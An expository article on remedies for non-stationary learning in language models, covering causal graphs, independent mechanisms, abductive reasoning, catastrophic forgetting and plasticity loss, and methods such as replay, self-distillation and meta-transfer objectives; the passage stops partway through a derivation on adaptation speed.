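# Causal structure and abductive reasoning as remedies for non-stationary learning in language models

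## Background: changing data, causal models and abduction

A language model assigns probabilities to what comes next in a text, and training adjusts its parameters until those probabilities fit a large collection of documents. Non-stationary learning is learning from data whose distribution changes over time. Text is an example, because events, products, slang and audiences all change what people write and ask. A model trained on last year's text may lack newer facts or rely on patterns that no longer hold. If developers train it further on new text, it may lose earlier skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. One family of proposals aims to remedy these problems by changing how a model organises its knowledge. A model that represented what causes what, and could work out which part of the world had changed, would have less to relearn. Most of the ideas behind these proposals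 come from statistics and the philosophy of science, and predate language models.

### Training on a fixed distribution

Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, sets out the standard recipe. Let x be an input and y the desired output, such as a film review and its sentiment, or an English sentence and its French translation. Let p(x, y) be the true distribution of such pairs, and let ℓ_θ(x, y) measure how badly a model with parameters θ does on one of them. The aim is a low expected risk, the average loss over everything p can produce:

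L(θ) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼ₚ [ ℓ_θ(x, y) ]

Nobody can compute that average, so training minimises the empirical risk instead, which is the mean loss over n collected examples:

L̂(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ_θ(xᵢ, yᵢ)

For a language model, x is the text so far and y is the next word or word fragment.

Going from the second quantity to the first requires assuming that the examples are independent draws from one distribution and that future cases will come from that same distribution. Statisticians call this assumption "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) points out that when it holds, learning theory guarantees that suitable algorithms approach the lowest achievable risk as data accumulate. The guarantee covers only p. Distribution shift, a difference between the distribution a model learned from and the one it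 now meets, can in principle be arbitrarily bad. Michel gives the extreme case of a yes-or-no task in which the new distribution swaps the probabilities of the two answers, so the better a model was before, the worse it is now.

Goyal and Bengio (2020) point out in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* that without the i.i.d. assumption, we can conclude nothing about performance on a changed distribution unless some new assumption relates the old distribution to the new one. Causal structure is a candidate for that new assumption.

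Language models already face changing data. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) examined three training corpora built from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found drift in document length, in the mix of topics and in measures of meaning. Models also did worse the further apart in time their training and test text were. The drop was larger when models trained on past text were tested on future text, the direction deployed models always face, than when the order was reversed.

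### Inputs, outcomes and the relation between them

A joint distribution factors in two ways, p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y), and the usual names for types of distribution shift depend on which factor changes. The definitions below follow *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025).

| Type of shift | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | the inputs, p(x) | the outcome given the input |
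| Label shift, or prior probability shift | the frequency of outcomes, p(y) | the input given the outcome |
| Concept shift | the outcome given the input | the inputs, p(x) |

Covariate shift is roughly what happens when a translation system trained mostly on news articles receives social media comments, so that the sentences change but the task stays the same. Michel uses this example to illustrate distribution shift in general. Chatbots face a similar problem. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) compared a model trained on earlier user prompts with one trained on prompts from the same period as the test, using GPT-4o to judge the answers. Both the performance gap and the measured drift in the prompts grew with the number of months between training and test. It is harder to say whether this was pure covariate shift, since the right answers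 may have changed along with the users' questions.

In medicine, label shift occurs when an illness becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same. Something similar can happen to a company's customer reviews after a botched update, when a larger share of reviews are angry but angry customers write much as they did before. A sentiment classifier trained before the update will be too inclined to label an ambiguous review positive, because the base rate it learned is out of date.

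Concept shift occurs when the same input comes to require a different output. For example, the correct answer to "Who governs this country?" can change after an election. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) repeats an earlier proposal that a model should keep the facts that have not changed, update those that have, and acquire new ones. Michel gives a subtler example from the detection of toxic language. Some communities have reclaimed slurs once aimed at them, so the same sentence may be an insult from one speaker and harmless from another. If the system cannot see who is speaking, a change in the mix of speakers will look like a change in what the words mean. The speaker is then a latent variable, which the system does not observe and must infer.

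Real data rarely fit only one row of the table. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a taxonomy of work on how language systems generalise, reserves the term "full shift" for cases in which both p(x) and p(y|x) change. A more basic limitation is that the three definitions describe a change in a formula but not what happened in the world to produce it. Causal models are an attempt to describe that.

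### Causal graphs, mechanisms and interventions

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. The variables with arrows into V are its parents. In the account that the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in *Causal inference in statistics*, gives, each variable takes its value from a function of its parents and of some unobserved background factors. That function is the variable's mechanism, and in probabilistic terms it amounts to a conditional distribution, P(vᵢ | paᵢ), where paᵢ stands for the values of the parents. If the graph contains no loops and the background factors are independent of one another, the whole distribution is a product of mechanisms:

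P(v₁, …, vₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(vᵢ | paᵢ)

A two-variable example shows how this works. Let X = 1 if a town has an outbreak of fever and X = 0 if not. Let Y = 1 if the local newspaper reports fever and Y = 0 if it does not. Outbreaks cause reports, so the graph is X → Y and the factorisation is P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x). Suppose that P(X=1) = 0.5, that the newspaper reports nine out of ten outbreaks, P(Y=1|X=1) = 0.9, and that it falsely reports fever one time in ten when there is no outbreak, P(Y=1|X=0) = 0.1. Multiplying P(x) by P(y|x) gives the joint table.

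| | Y = 1 (report) | Y = 0 (no report) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X = 1 (outbreak) | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| X = 0 (no outbreak) | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The table also gives P(X=1|Y=1) = 0.45/0.50 = 0.9. A model with the arrow reversed, in which reports cause outbreaks, fits the four numbers perfectly with P(y) P(x|y). No amount of data of this kind would distinguish the two models. The direction of the arrow is therefore a problem of identifiability, which concerns whether a given kind of data, together with given assumptions, determines the answer.

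The two models part company as soon as somebody interferes. An intervention is a change made from outside to a variable or a mechanism. Pearl writes do(X = x) for the operation that removes the mechanism of X and sets X to x, leaving the other mechanisms alone. For a set S of variables forced to take the values s, the new distribution is the old product with the factors for S struck out:

P(v | do(s)) = ∏ P(vᵢ | paᵢ), taken over the variables Vᵢ outside S,

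for every v that agrees with s, and zero for every other v. This is the truncated factorisation.

Suppose a prankster at the printing works inserts a fever report whether or not there is an outbreak. This is the intervention do(Y = 1). Removing P(y|x) leaves P(x), so the probability of an outbreak is still 0.5. A reader who sees a report in an ordinary week should put it at 0.9. If the arrow were reversed, so that reports caused outbreaks, both probabilities would be 0.9, and suppressing the newspaper would appear to make an outbreak less likely.

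A soft intervention replaces one mechanism with another instead of fixing a variable's value. For example, a new editor may decide to cover only half of all outbreaks, so that P(Y=1|X=1) falls from 0.9 to 0.5. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, model distribution shifts as interventions on the process that generates the data, but note that some changes do not fit this description naturally, including changes in the set of variables and the introduction of selection bias. Both are common in text. A new disease adds a variable that no earlier document mentions, and an archive that keeps only the most popular articles introduces selection bias even if journalists write as they did before.

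### The principle of independent mechanisms

A joint distribution can be factorised in many ways that all reproduce the same data. The case for using the causal factorisation when the data change rests on a further claim, the principle of independent causal mechanisms. As Schölkopf and colleagues state it, changing one mechanism in a system leaves the others unchanged, and knowing one reveals nothing about the others. The variables themselves can still depend heavily on each other, as outbreaks and reports do.

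Their illustration uses weather stations. Altitude affects temperature. The spread of altitudes differs between Austria and Switzerland, so the joint distribution of altitude and temperature differs too. But the distribution of temperature at a given altitude should be nearly the same in both countries, because the physics is the same. A rule learned in one country for predicting altitude from temperature would not hold in the other.

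The outbreak table behaves in the same way. Suppose a vaccination campaign cuts P(X=1) from 0.5 to 0.1 while the newspaper's reporting habits stay the same. Only one number changes in the causal factorisation, but all three change in the reversed one: P(Y=1) drops from 0.5 to 0.18, P(X=1|Y=1) from 0.9 to 0.5, and P(X=1|Y=0) from 0.1 to about 0.012. The name for this shift depends on the task. It is a covariate shift when predicting reports from outbreaks and a label shift when predicting outbreaks from reports.

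Schölkopf and colleagues generalise from such cases to the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, according to which a small change in the data usually comes from a change in only a few mechanisms. This is an empirical hypothesis and could fail. For example, a war might change the rate of disease, the newspaper's staffing and doctors' readiness to talk to its reporters in the same month.

Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, argue that this also applies to language, provided one looks at how people produced the data. Summaries are written from articles, so a system that predicts summaries works from cause to effect. In review sentiment, the writer's opinion causes the text, so a classifier works from effect back to cause. Question answering can go either way. Annotators for the SQuAD dataset wrote questions to fit passages already chosen,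 while Natural Questions began with real search queries. If the principle holds, a change in the inputs should do less damage when a system predicts from cause to effect. Jin and colleagues surveyed 30 published results on adapting language systems to new domains and found them consistent with this expectation, though the evidence is only suggestive because the tasks differ in more than causal direction. They also caution that a teacher who knows the pupils will shape questions to suit them, in which case the process that produces questions is no longer independent of the one that produces answers.

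A language model has a further difficulty that the weather stations do not, because it receives strings of words instead of a list of variables. Schölkopf and colleagues acknowledge that most work on causality takes the variables as given. The choice of variables also affects sparsity. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, contrast two accounts of a broken vase, one in terms of stress and cracks spreading through countless molecules, the other in terms of a cat and a shelf. Only the second has a single obvious cause. They argue that even with good variables, the formalism captures some human causal knowledge poorly, such as how easily people apply what they know about cups to bowls.

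### Deduction, induction and abduction

Even when the mechanisms are known, recognising from new evidence that one of them has changed requires reasoning from effects to causes. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished this kind of inference from two others with an example about beans. Someone enters a room and finds several bags of beans and, on the table, a handful of white ones. The example involves a rule (all the beans from this bag are white), a case (these beans are from this bag) and a result (these beans are white). Each kind of inference infers one of these statements from the other two.

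| Inference | Starts from | Concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | rule and case | result: these beans are white |
| Induction | case and result | rule: all the beans from this bag are white |
| Abduction | rule and result | case: these beans are from this bag |

In the town with the newspaper, someone who knows the paper's habits and hears of an outbreak expects a report. Peirce calls this deduction. Estimating the figure of 0.9 by tallying outbreaks and reports for years is induction. Using knowledge of the paper's habits to infer an outbreak from a report is abduction. This last inference is fallible, and it depends on background knowledge that can become outdated. Before the vaccination campaign, an outbreak was by far the better explanation of a report, but afterwards a false alarm was equally likely.

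Peirce first called abduction "hypothesis". His later version runs roughly as follows: a surprising fact C is observed; if A were true, C would be unremarkable; so there is reason to suspect A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* records an objection by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Peirce held that abduction alone introduces new ideas, but A already appears in the second premise, so someone must have thought of it beforehand. Modern philosophers mostly use the word for a later stage, accepting a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals, which they call inference to the best explanation. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian et al., 2026), a survey of abductive reasoning in language models, includes both stages and calls them hypothesis generation and hypothesis selection. A model facing changed data needs both, because it has to generate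 an explanation before it can select it.

Abduction also differs from deduction in that new information can overturn its conclusions, which suits it to a changing world. A valid deduction remains valid whatever premises are added. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives the example of two former friends seen jogging together after a terrible row. The natural explanation is that they have made up, but it stops being the natural explanation once we learn that they still have business to settle.

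### The proposal

Compositional generalisation is the ability to correctly handle new combinations of parts a learner has met separately. A model would show this ability if it learned how newspapers cover floods and how fevers spread, then worked out how a newspaper would cover a fever without having seen an example.

Goyal and Bengio combine this ability with the causal ideas. They propose separating stable knowledge, the mechanisms, from volatile knowledge, the values of variables, and storing the mechanisms as small modules that a system can recombine as needed. They attribute changes in distribution to interventions that affect only a few mechanisms at a time. Abduction is useful when the data change for an unknown reason. If fever reports suddenly doubled, a model built this way would compare possible explanations, such as more frequent outbreaks or a less strict editor. It would then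 revise the mechanism whose change best explains the evidence and keep the rest.

Goyal and Bengio leave open how to implement all this efficiently in a single system. They also concede that such built-in assumptions may help less when the dataset is very large, and they expect the benefit to be easier to see when a learner has only a few examples from the new distribution. Language models train on very large datasets, so the proposal is most likely to help them soon after a change, while there is still little text about it.

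## What goes wrong when a language model keeps learning

Developers usually update a language model by training it further on newer text or by fine-tuning it on a smaller set of examples chosen for some purpose. Either method can cause catastrophic forgetting or reduce plasticity, the model's capacity to keep learning new things, even when the new data contains no errors.

### How an update overwrites old knowledge

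Training proceeds in small steps, each of which shifts the parameters θ slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. With a step size η, known as the learning rate, and a loss ℓ_new on the new text, one basic step is

θ′ = θ − η ∇ℓ_new(θ)

Facts do not have parameters of their own, so the step also changes the model's output f_old on older inputs. For a small step the change is roughly

f_old(θ′) − f_old(θ) ≈ −η ∇f_old(θ) · ∇ℓ_new(θ)

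This is zero only if the two gradients are at right angles. If the old output was already correct, any movement makes it worse.

Suppose a tiny model outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with both weights at 0.5. For the old input (1, 1), it correctly outputs 1. For a new input (1, 0), it outputs 0.5, but the right output is also 1. Training on the new example alone raises w₁ to 1 and leaves w₂ unchanged, because x₂ is zero. The model now gets the new input right but outputs 1.5 for the old one. Weights of 1 and 0 would have fitted both examples, but training missed that solution because the loss no longer included the old example.

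Sometimes a model can't learn something new without losing some of what it already knows. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6 million parameters on English and Spanish text, then fine-tuned them on Spanish. A model first trained on 20 tokens (words or word fragments) per parameter could improve its Spanish without losing English. A model first trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter had almost no spare capacity, so it had to give up some of one language to improve in the other.

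Training on correct examples can still harm a model if their style is unfamiliar. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows mathematically that, in a simple linear classifier, fitting the stylistic preferences of a new task can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers on old ones. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani et al., 2026) reports a similar effect in Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model that reasons at length before answering. After the model was fine-tuned on medical questions whose sample answers contained no reasoning, its average response shrank from 4,612 tokens to 3,273, and its accuracy on the medical task itself fell from 31.2% to 23.5%.

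### How plasticity declines

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models of 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in sequence, with 5 billion tokens of each, repeating the sequence for up to 48 cycles. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, a language not among the eight, and measured how quickly the copy's loss fell.

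At first, practice on other languages helped most of the models learn Vietnamese. Eventually they all began to learn it more slowly than before. The decline started immediately after the first cycle for the 5- and 12-million-parameter models, but only after the seventh for the 83-million-parameter one. The fitted rule for its onset is

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.8269

where P is the number of parameters, leaving out the embedding table, and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks. Doubling a model's size therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a model with a billion parameters the rule predicts onset after 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. That is an extrapolation from much smaller models, and the measured effects were often only a few per cent or less.

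Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when the eight languages were mixed throughout training, so that the distribution never changed. This limits what a causal remedy could achieve, because identifying what has changed in the world would not help with a loss of plasticity that occurs without any change.

The cause of the loss of plasticity remains unclear. Many units in the larger networks became nearly inactive. In the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of the units in one layer were dormant, meaning their activity was at most 1% of the layer's average. But the 12-million-parameter model lost plasticity severely without a continuing rise in dormant units. Growth in parameter magnitudes and changes in attention patterns did not track the decline any better.

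### Measuring what a model has lost

Suppose a model takes a test of 100 old questions and 100 new ones, before and after an update.

| | Right before | Newly wrong | Newly right | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 old questions | 80 | 12 | 8 | 76 |
| 100 new questions | 20 | 0 | 70 | 90 |

Accuracy is 90% on recent data but 83% on all the data so far (166 out of 200). The model now gets twelve old questions wrong that it used to get right, but accuracy on the old questions has dropped by only four points because it also gets eight right that it used to get wrong. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) measures the net change and the losses separately. If G answers become right and L become wrong out of N, the net change in percentage points is 100(G − L)/N, here −4. The share of once-correct answers that are now wrong is L divided by the number right beforehand, here 12/80,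 or 15%.

Lucky guesses inflate the count of losses on multiple-choice tests. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) assume that a model that doesn't know an answer guesses evenly among k options, and that its guesses before and after training are independent. With four options, the expected share of questions that go from right to wrong by luck is (1 − 0.80)/3 × (1 − 0.76), or 1.6%. Subtracting that leaves 10.4 real losses per 100 questions instead of 12.

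Harmon and colleagues applied this measure to nearly 30 commonly used combinations of model and training method. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, which is milder than much of the literature suggests. It was highest on questions about culture and general knowledge, while mathematics often improved. Tests at the end of training can miss a temporary loss. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a "stability gap", in which performance on old tasks drops sharply when a new one begins and then partly recovers.

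### Writing facts into the weights one at a time

The damage can be much greater when a model learns facts one at a time. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught twenty invented facts to Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They trained on each fact separately and merged the update into the model before starting on the next. They then tested whether the model could use the facts as well as repeat them, for example by asking whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen.

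When the training data repeated each fact in two fixed formats, the final model correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts. When each fact came as 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions and consequences, it correctly answered 46%. On a second set of facts, the scores were 2.9% and 36.8%.

O'Neill and colleagues trained the model on one fact and then on ten more, changing the training data for the first fact independently of the data for the later ones. Using varied examples for the later facts raised accuracy on the first by 37.6 percentage points, while using them for the first fact itself made no clear difference. Accuracy on the first fact therefore depended on how disruptive the later updates were. Varied examples may be less disruptive partly because repeating one sentence moved the weights further than the same number of steps on varied examples.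 Even with varied examples, average accuracy on a small set of unrelated problems fell from 81.0% to 62.3% over twenty updates.

### Lost, or no longer elicited

A model that answers a question wrongly may still retain some knowledge of the answer. O'Neill and colleagues looked at 54 cases in which a model trained on repeated sentences failed every question about an earlier fact. Learning the fact had made a sentence stating it more probable, and a median of 69% of that increase remained. About 69% of the wrong answers contained material from a fact learned later. The newer facts seem to have displaced the older ones when the model answered, although the experiment did not show that anyone could recover the old answers.

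Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, attempted recovery directly. They trained models on a succession of classification tasks, such as identifying the topic of an article or the intent of a customer's message. Their measure of stability is backward transfer,

BWT = (1/(T−1)) Σᵢ (a_T,i − a_i,i), for i from 1 to T−1,

where a_t,i is the score on task i after training on task t. Plain sequential fine-tuning gave an average of about −87 points in the generative models when Kim and colleagues scored the answers the models actually produced. They then froze everything except the output layer, which turns internal representations into words, and retrained that layer alone. Final accuracy rose from 11.07% to 74.73%, against 96.38% for a model trained on all the tasks together. Roughly three quarters of the deficit was therefore a failure to read out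 information that was still there. For a method that used distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's outputs, the same repair raised accuracy from 40.72% to 95.56%.

After plain fine-tuning, retraining the output layer left almost no deficit on one dataset about relations between entities, but a deficit of about 44 points on another. Retraining required labelled examples of the old tasks, so these figures measure how much can be recovered in favourable conditions.

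Kim and colleagues also measured how well the models' internal representations separated the classes, without using an output layer. Models that preserved old structure better tended to gain less from new tasks, with an average correlation of −0.74. Some negative correlation is expected because the score just after learning a task enters both measures with opposite signs. But the correlation was negative in all 150 combinations of model and scoring method, whereas scores from the output layer showed no consistent pattern.

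### Replay and regularisation

To show that causal structure or abduction helps, a method that uses either one must outperform remedies that use neither. Abstraction-augmented training, which aims to separate stable structure from changing detail, must also outperform those remedies.

Replay mixes old examples into the new training data. In the two-weight model above, alternating between the examples would lead to the weights 1 and 0, which fit both. Regularisation instead adds a penalty for changing the model. In elastic weight consolidation, a well-known version, the loss is

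L = L_new + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where θᵢ* is the old value of a parameter, Fᵢ estimates how much it mattered for earlier tasks, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Meinert and colleagues point out that protection of this kind accumulates, and that without a rule for relaxing obsolete constraints it does not support continued revision. A model of what has changed in the world might supply such a rule.

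Marek and colleagues combined the two ideas by penalising changes in the model's predictions on old text. Their penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. They also showed that the original old text is not required. Given only the marker that begins a document, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct generated passages resembling its original training data. Replaying these passages almost eliminated forgetting on three knowledge and science tests while the model learned Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Ordinary next-token training on a substitute corpus from another model made forgetting worse than no replay, so the choice of penalty matters as much as the presence of old text.

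These are strong results for a simple method, but the old data in these experiments remained correct. In a changing world, some old text becomes false, and replaying it would preserve the errors too.

Keeping the updates separate has worked less well. O'Neill and colleagues used LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices instead of the full weights, and added a penalty that pushed each new update into directions earlier ones had not used. Overlap between updates fell by more than half, but accuracy on earlier facts was 46.7%, compared with 44.4% without the penalty.

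### Training on the model's own outputs

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on text someone else wrote. On-policy training uses answers the model has just produced, which should require smaller changes to the model. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues did this by running one model in two roles. The "teacher" copy receives a question and a sample answer, while the "student" copy receives only the question. The student generates an answer, and training moves the student's token probabilities towards the teacher's.

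A test of self-distillation used Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which were not in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's training data. Some questions were directly about the facts in the articles, and others depended on those facts indirectly, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year.

| Method | Direct questions, all details correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
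| Supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| Correct article supplied in the prompt | 91% | 100% |

Self-distillation took about four times as long as supervised fine-tuning. It also depends on the model's ability to learn from an example in its prompt, and with a 3-billion-parameter model it did worse than supervised fine-tuning on science questions.

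Self-distillation's advantage in retention may be due partly to how Shenfeld and colleagues tuned the baselines, since they chose each baseline's settings by performance on the new task alone. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, repeated the comparison with settings chosen for both learning and retention. On a tool-use task, a lower learning rate and smaller batches lowered supervised fine-tuning's new-task accuracy by about one percentage point but reduced its loss on earlier abilities by more than nine points. With both methods tuned this way, supervised fine-tuning gained 34.6 points on science questions and lost 1.4 elsewhere, while self-distillation gained 37.0 and lost 3.2. Self-distillation was still clearly better on bar-exam questions, gaining 26.7 points and losing 5.4, while supervised fine-tuning gained 23.3 and lost 9.9.

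O'Neill and colleagues found that on-policy distillation retained 27% to 31% for facts learned one at a time. Distillation from fixed outputs retained less (13%), and supervised training on varied examples retained more (46%). If a causal method beats only a carelessly tuned version of supervised fine-tuning, that is weak evidence for the method.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

In reinforcement learning, which is also on-policy, the model tries answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared it with supervised fine-tuning on mathematics, science and tool use in a 3-billion-parameter model. When the two methods reached similar accuracy on a new task, reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities much better. The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best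 trade-offs between new-task accuracy and earlier abilities, so poor tuning is a less obvious explanation here.

They argue that the KL divergence between the old and new models, measured on the new task, predicts forgetting. This divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in language models. In the image experiment, they could also calculate which correct labels would change the model least, and supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) likewise attributes reinforcement learning's advantage mainly to on-policy data, and found that periodically refreshing the training examples was often enough to reduce forgetting.

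Some evidence suggests that forgetting does not simply increase with a model's KL divergence from the original. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), the model trained by reinforcement learning retained more of its earlier ability than the one given supervised training, despite diverging further. Supervised training changed the outputs less but reorganised more of the internal circuitry.

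Reinforcement learning can also create its own distribution shift. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, studied a common method in which a model learns from the contrast between good and bad answers to the same problem. Problems that the model always or never solves provide no signal, so the effective training data change as the model improves, even with a fixed set of problems. They then used the successful answers from such runs for supervised training, either in their original order or shuffled. The original order caused more forgetting in all six comparisons. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on programming problems, the success rate on each problem fell from its best by an average of 12.4 points with the original order and 4.3 points with the shuffled order. Replaying earlier successes reduced forgetting in all six cases, though it lowered final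 single-attempt accuracy in three of them.

### Supplying new facts in the context

The remaining option is to leave the weights unchanged and put new facts in the prompt. This gave the best scores in the disaster-article experiment, but the test always supplied the correct article, and a real search system sometimes retrieves the wrong one. In the experiment with invented facts, the Qwen3 model without further training gave acceptable answers to 91% of questions when the relevant fact was in its prompt and 4% when it was not.

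A language model that keeps training can get worse at using facts even when they are in its prompt. O'Neill and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B facts it had never been taught and asked questions that required applying them or combining them with other knowledge. It answered 83.3% correctly before the twenty updates and 73.9% afterwards, with the facts in the prompt both times.

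## Why a causal model should adapt faster, and when it does not

Replay and regularisation limit the damage an update does, but neither uses information about what has changed in the world. A causal model could use that information, because if it has a separate part for each mechanism and only one mechanism has changed, only that part needs new data. This argument assumes that the world usually changes a little at a time and that a model with fewer parameters to update will learn faster. Theorists have found simple cases where such a model learns more slowly.

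### Sparse mechanism shift

According to the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, a small change in the data should involve only a few mechanisms. Schölkopf and colleagues trace the idea to the economist Herbert Simon, who held that the true causal order is the one that stays the same under the right sort of intervention.

One reason to expect sparse changes is that many changes result from someone's actions. In *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019) argue that an agent can seldom influence many underlying variables at once. For example, a vaccination campaign changes how often people fall ill but not the newspaper's reporting habits.

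A formal version appears in *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* by Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022). If a system has d mechanisms and I is the set that changed, the hypothesis is

0 < |I| < d

This is a weak condition, since a system in which 99 of 100 mechanisms changed would satisfy it. Practical methods often make a stronger assumption. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026), which models social survey data, starts from a prior under which each mechanism has only a small chance of changing in a new environment. So the sparsity of changes is partly an assumption, which the data may or may not overturn.

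For text, the evidence is indirect and concerns the independence of mechanisms more than the sparsity of changes. If inputs cause outputs, and the process that generates the inputs is independent of the rule that maps them to outputs, extra unlabelled inputs should reveal nothing about that rule. They should be more useful when the outputs cause the inputs. Jin and colleagues found that the results of over 100 published studies of learning from partly labelled data were consistent with these expectations.

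Goyal and Bengio treat sparse change as one of several inductive biases, which are a learner's preferences for one solution over others that fit the training data equally well. They take most of their list from ideas about conscious human thought. It includes the assumptions that variables people can name play causal roles, that each piece of knowledge involves few variables, that the same rule applies to many objects, and that people reason through short causal chains. They also draw on global workspace theory, which holds that specialised processes in the brain communicate through a narrow bottleneck, whose capacity Goyal and Bengio compare to the information in a single sentence. A neural network with a similar bottleneck would have to combine a few modules at a time, and the modules would need a common format so that one could replace another.

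Learning can be divided into a slow part, which captures what is stable across environments, and a fast part, which captures what is particular to the current one. The more the slow part captures, the fewer examples the fast part needs. The number of examples a model needs after a change is therefore a natural test of whether its built-in assumptions were right.

### The argument from parameter counts

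Bengio and colleagues had already proposed such a test for the simplest case, in which X causes Y and each variable has K possible values. One model stores P(x) and P(y|x), and the other stores P(y) and P(x|y). Both fit the old distribution perfectly before P(x) changes.

In the causal model, P(y|x) is still correct after the distribution changes. Individual new examples still push its parameters in different directions, but Bengio and colleagues prove that the expected gradient is zero because these parameters are already optimal for the new distribution. Only the K − 1 free parameters of P(x) need to change. In the reversed model, the change in P(x) alters both P(y) and P(x|y) through Bayes' rule, so all K² − 1 parameters need to change. With ten values per variable, the causal model has to adjust 9 parameters and the reversed model has to adjust 99.

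The vaccination campaign is the case K = 2, with one number to relearn in the causal model and three in the reversed one.

Learning theory suggests that the number of examples a model needs grows roughly in proportion to its free parameters, so Bengio and colleagues expected the causal model to need on the order of K examples and the reversed one on the order of K². They tested this with K = 10, using 100 training distributions and 100 changed versions of each. The causal model adapted faster, with the widest gap within the first 10 to 20 examples. The gap eventually closed because either model can learn the new distribution with enough data.

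### Using speed to find the cause

The same difference can serve as a training signal. Suppose nobody knows whether X causes Y or Y causes X. The learner keeps both models, along with a number γ that sets its current degree of belief in X → Y:

σ(γ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ))

After each change in the distribution, both models receive a short run of T new examples and update after every one. The likelihood of each model is the product of the probabilities it gave to the examples as they arrived,

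L_(X→Y) = ∏ₜ P_(X→Y)(xₜ, yₜ; θₜ)

where θₜ stands for its parameters at step t. A model that adapts quickly scores better on the later examples and ends with a higher likelihood. The meta-transfer objective is the loss

R = −log [ σ(γ) L_(X→Y) + (1 − σ(γ)) L_(Y→X) ]

and its gradient is

dR/dγ = σ(γ) − σ(γ + Δ), with Δ = log L_(X→Y) − log L_(Y→X)

The term σ(γ + Δ) is the probability Bayes' rule would give to X → Y after the run, so each update moves the belief towards that probability. Suppose γ = 0 and the X → Y model gave the new examples three times the probability that the other model did. Then σ(γ + Δ) is 0.75 and the gradient is −0.25. A step of size 1 raises γ to 0.25 and the belief from 0.5 to about 0.56.

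Over many changes, the belief settles on whichever model has the higher expected log-likelihood while adapting. In experiments with K = 10 and K = 100, it reached the true causal direction within 500 runs, although the learner had no information about what each intervention was. But the theorem guarantees only that the method finds the model that adapts faster, which may not be the causal one. The adaptation test changed only P(x), and Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that the causal model's advantage would have been smaller if P(y|x) had changed.

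### Distance matters more than the number of parameters

Standard guarantees for gradient descent typically do not depend on how many parameters need to change. Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2021), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, therefore looked at how far the parameters have to travel. For the average of the parameters over T steps, with learning rate c/√T, they use the bound

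E[ KL(p* ‖ p_θ̄) ] ≤ (δ/c + cB²) / (2√T), with δ = ‖θ⁽⁰⁾ − θ*‖²

Here p* is the new distribution, θ⁽⁰⁾ is the starting point, θ* is the nearest set of parameters that fits p*, and B is a limit on the size of the gradients, equal to 2 for both models. With the best choice of c, the number of examples needed to guarantee a given accuracy is proportional to δ, the squared distance from θ⁽⁰⁾ to θ*. Both models represent the same joint distribution, so they start with the same error on the new data, and δ is the main difference between their guarantees.

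The parameters are scores s. Each probability is proportional to eˢ, and the scores for each distribution average zero. For a yes-or-no variable, changing the log-odds by a adds a²/2 to δ.

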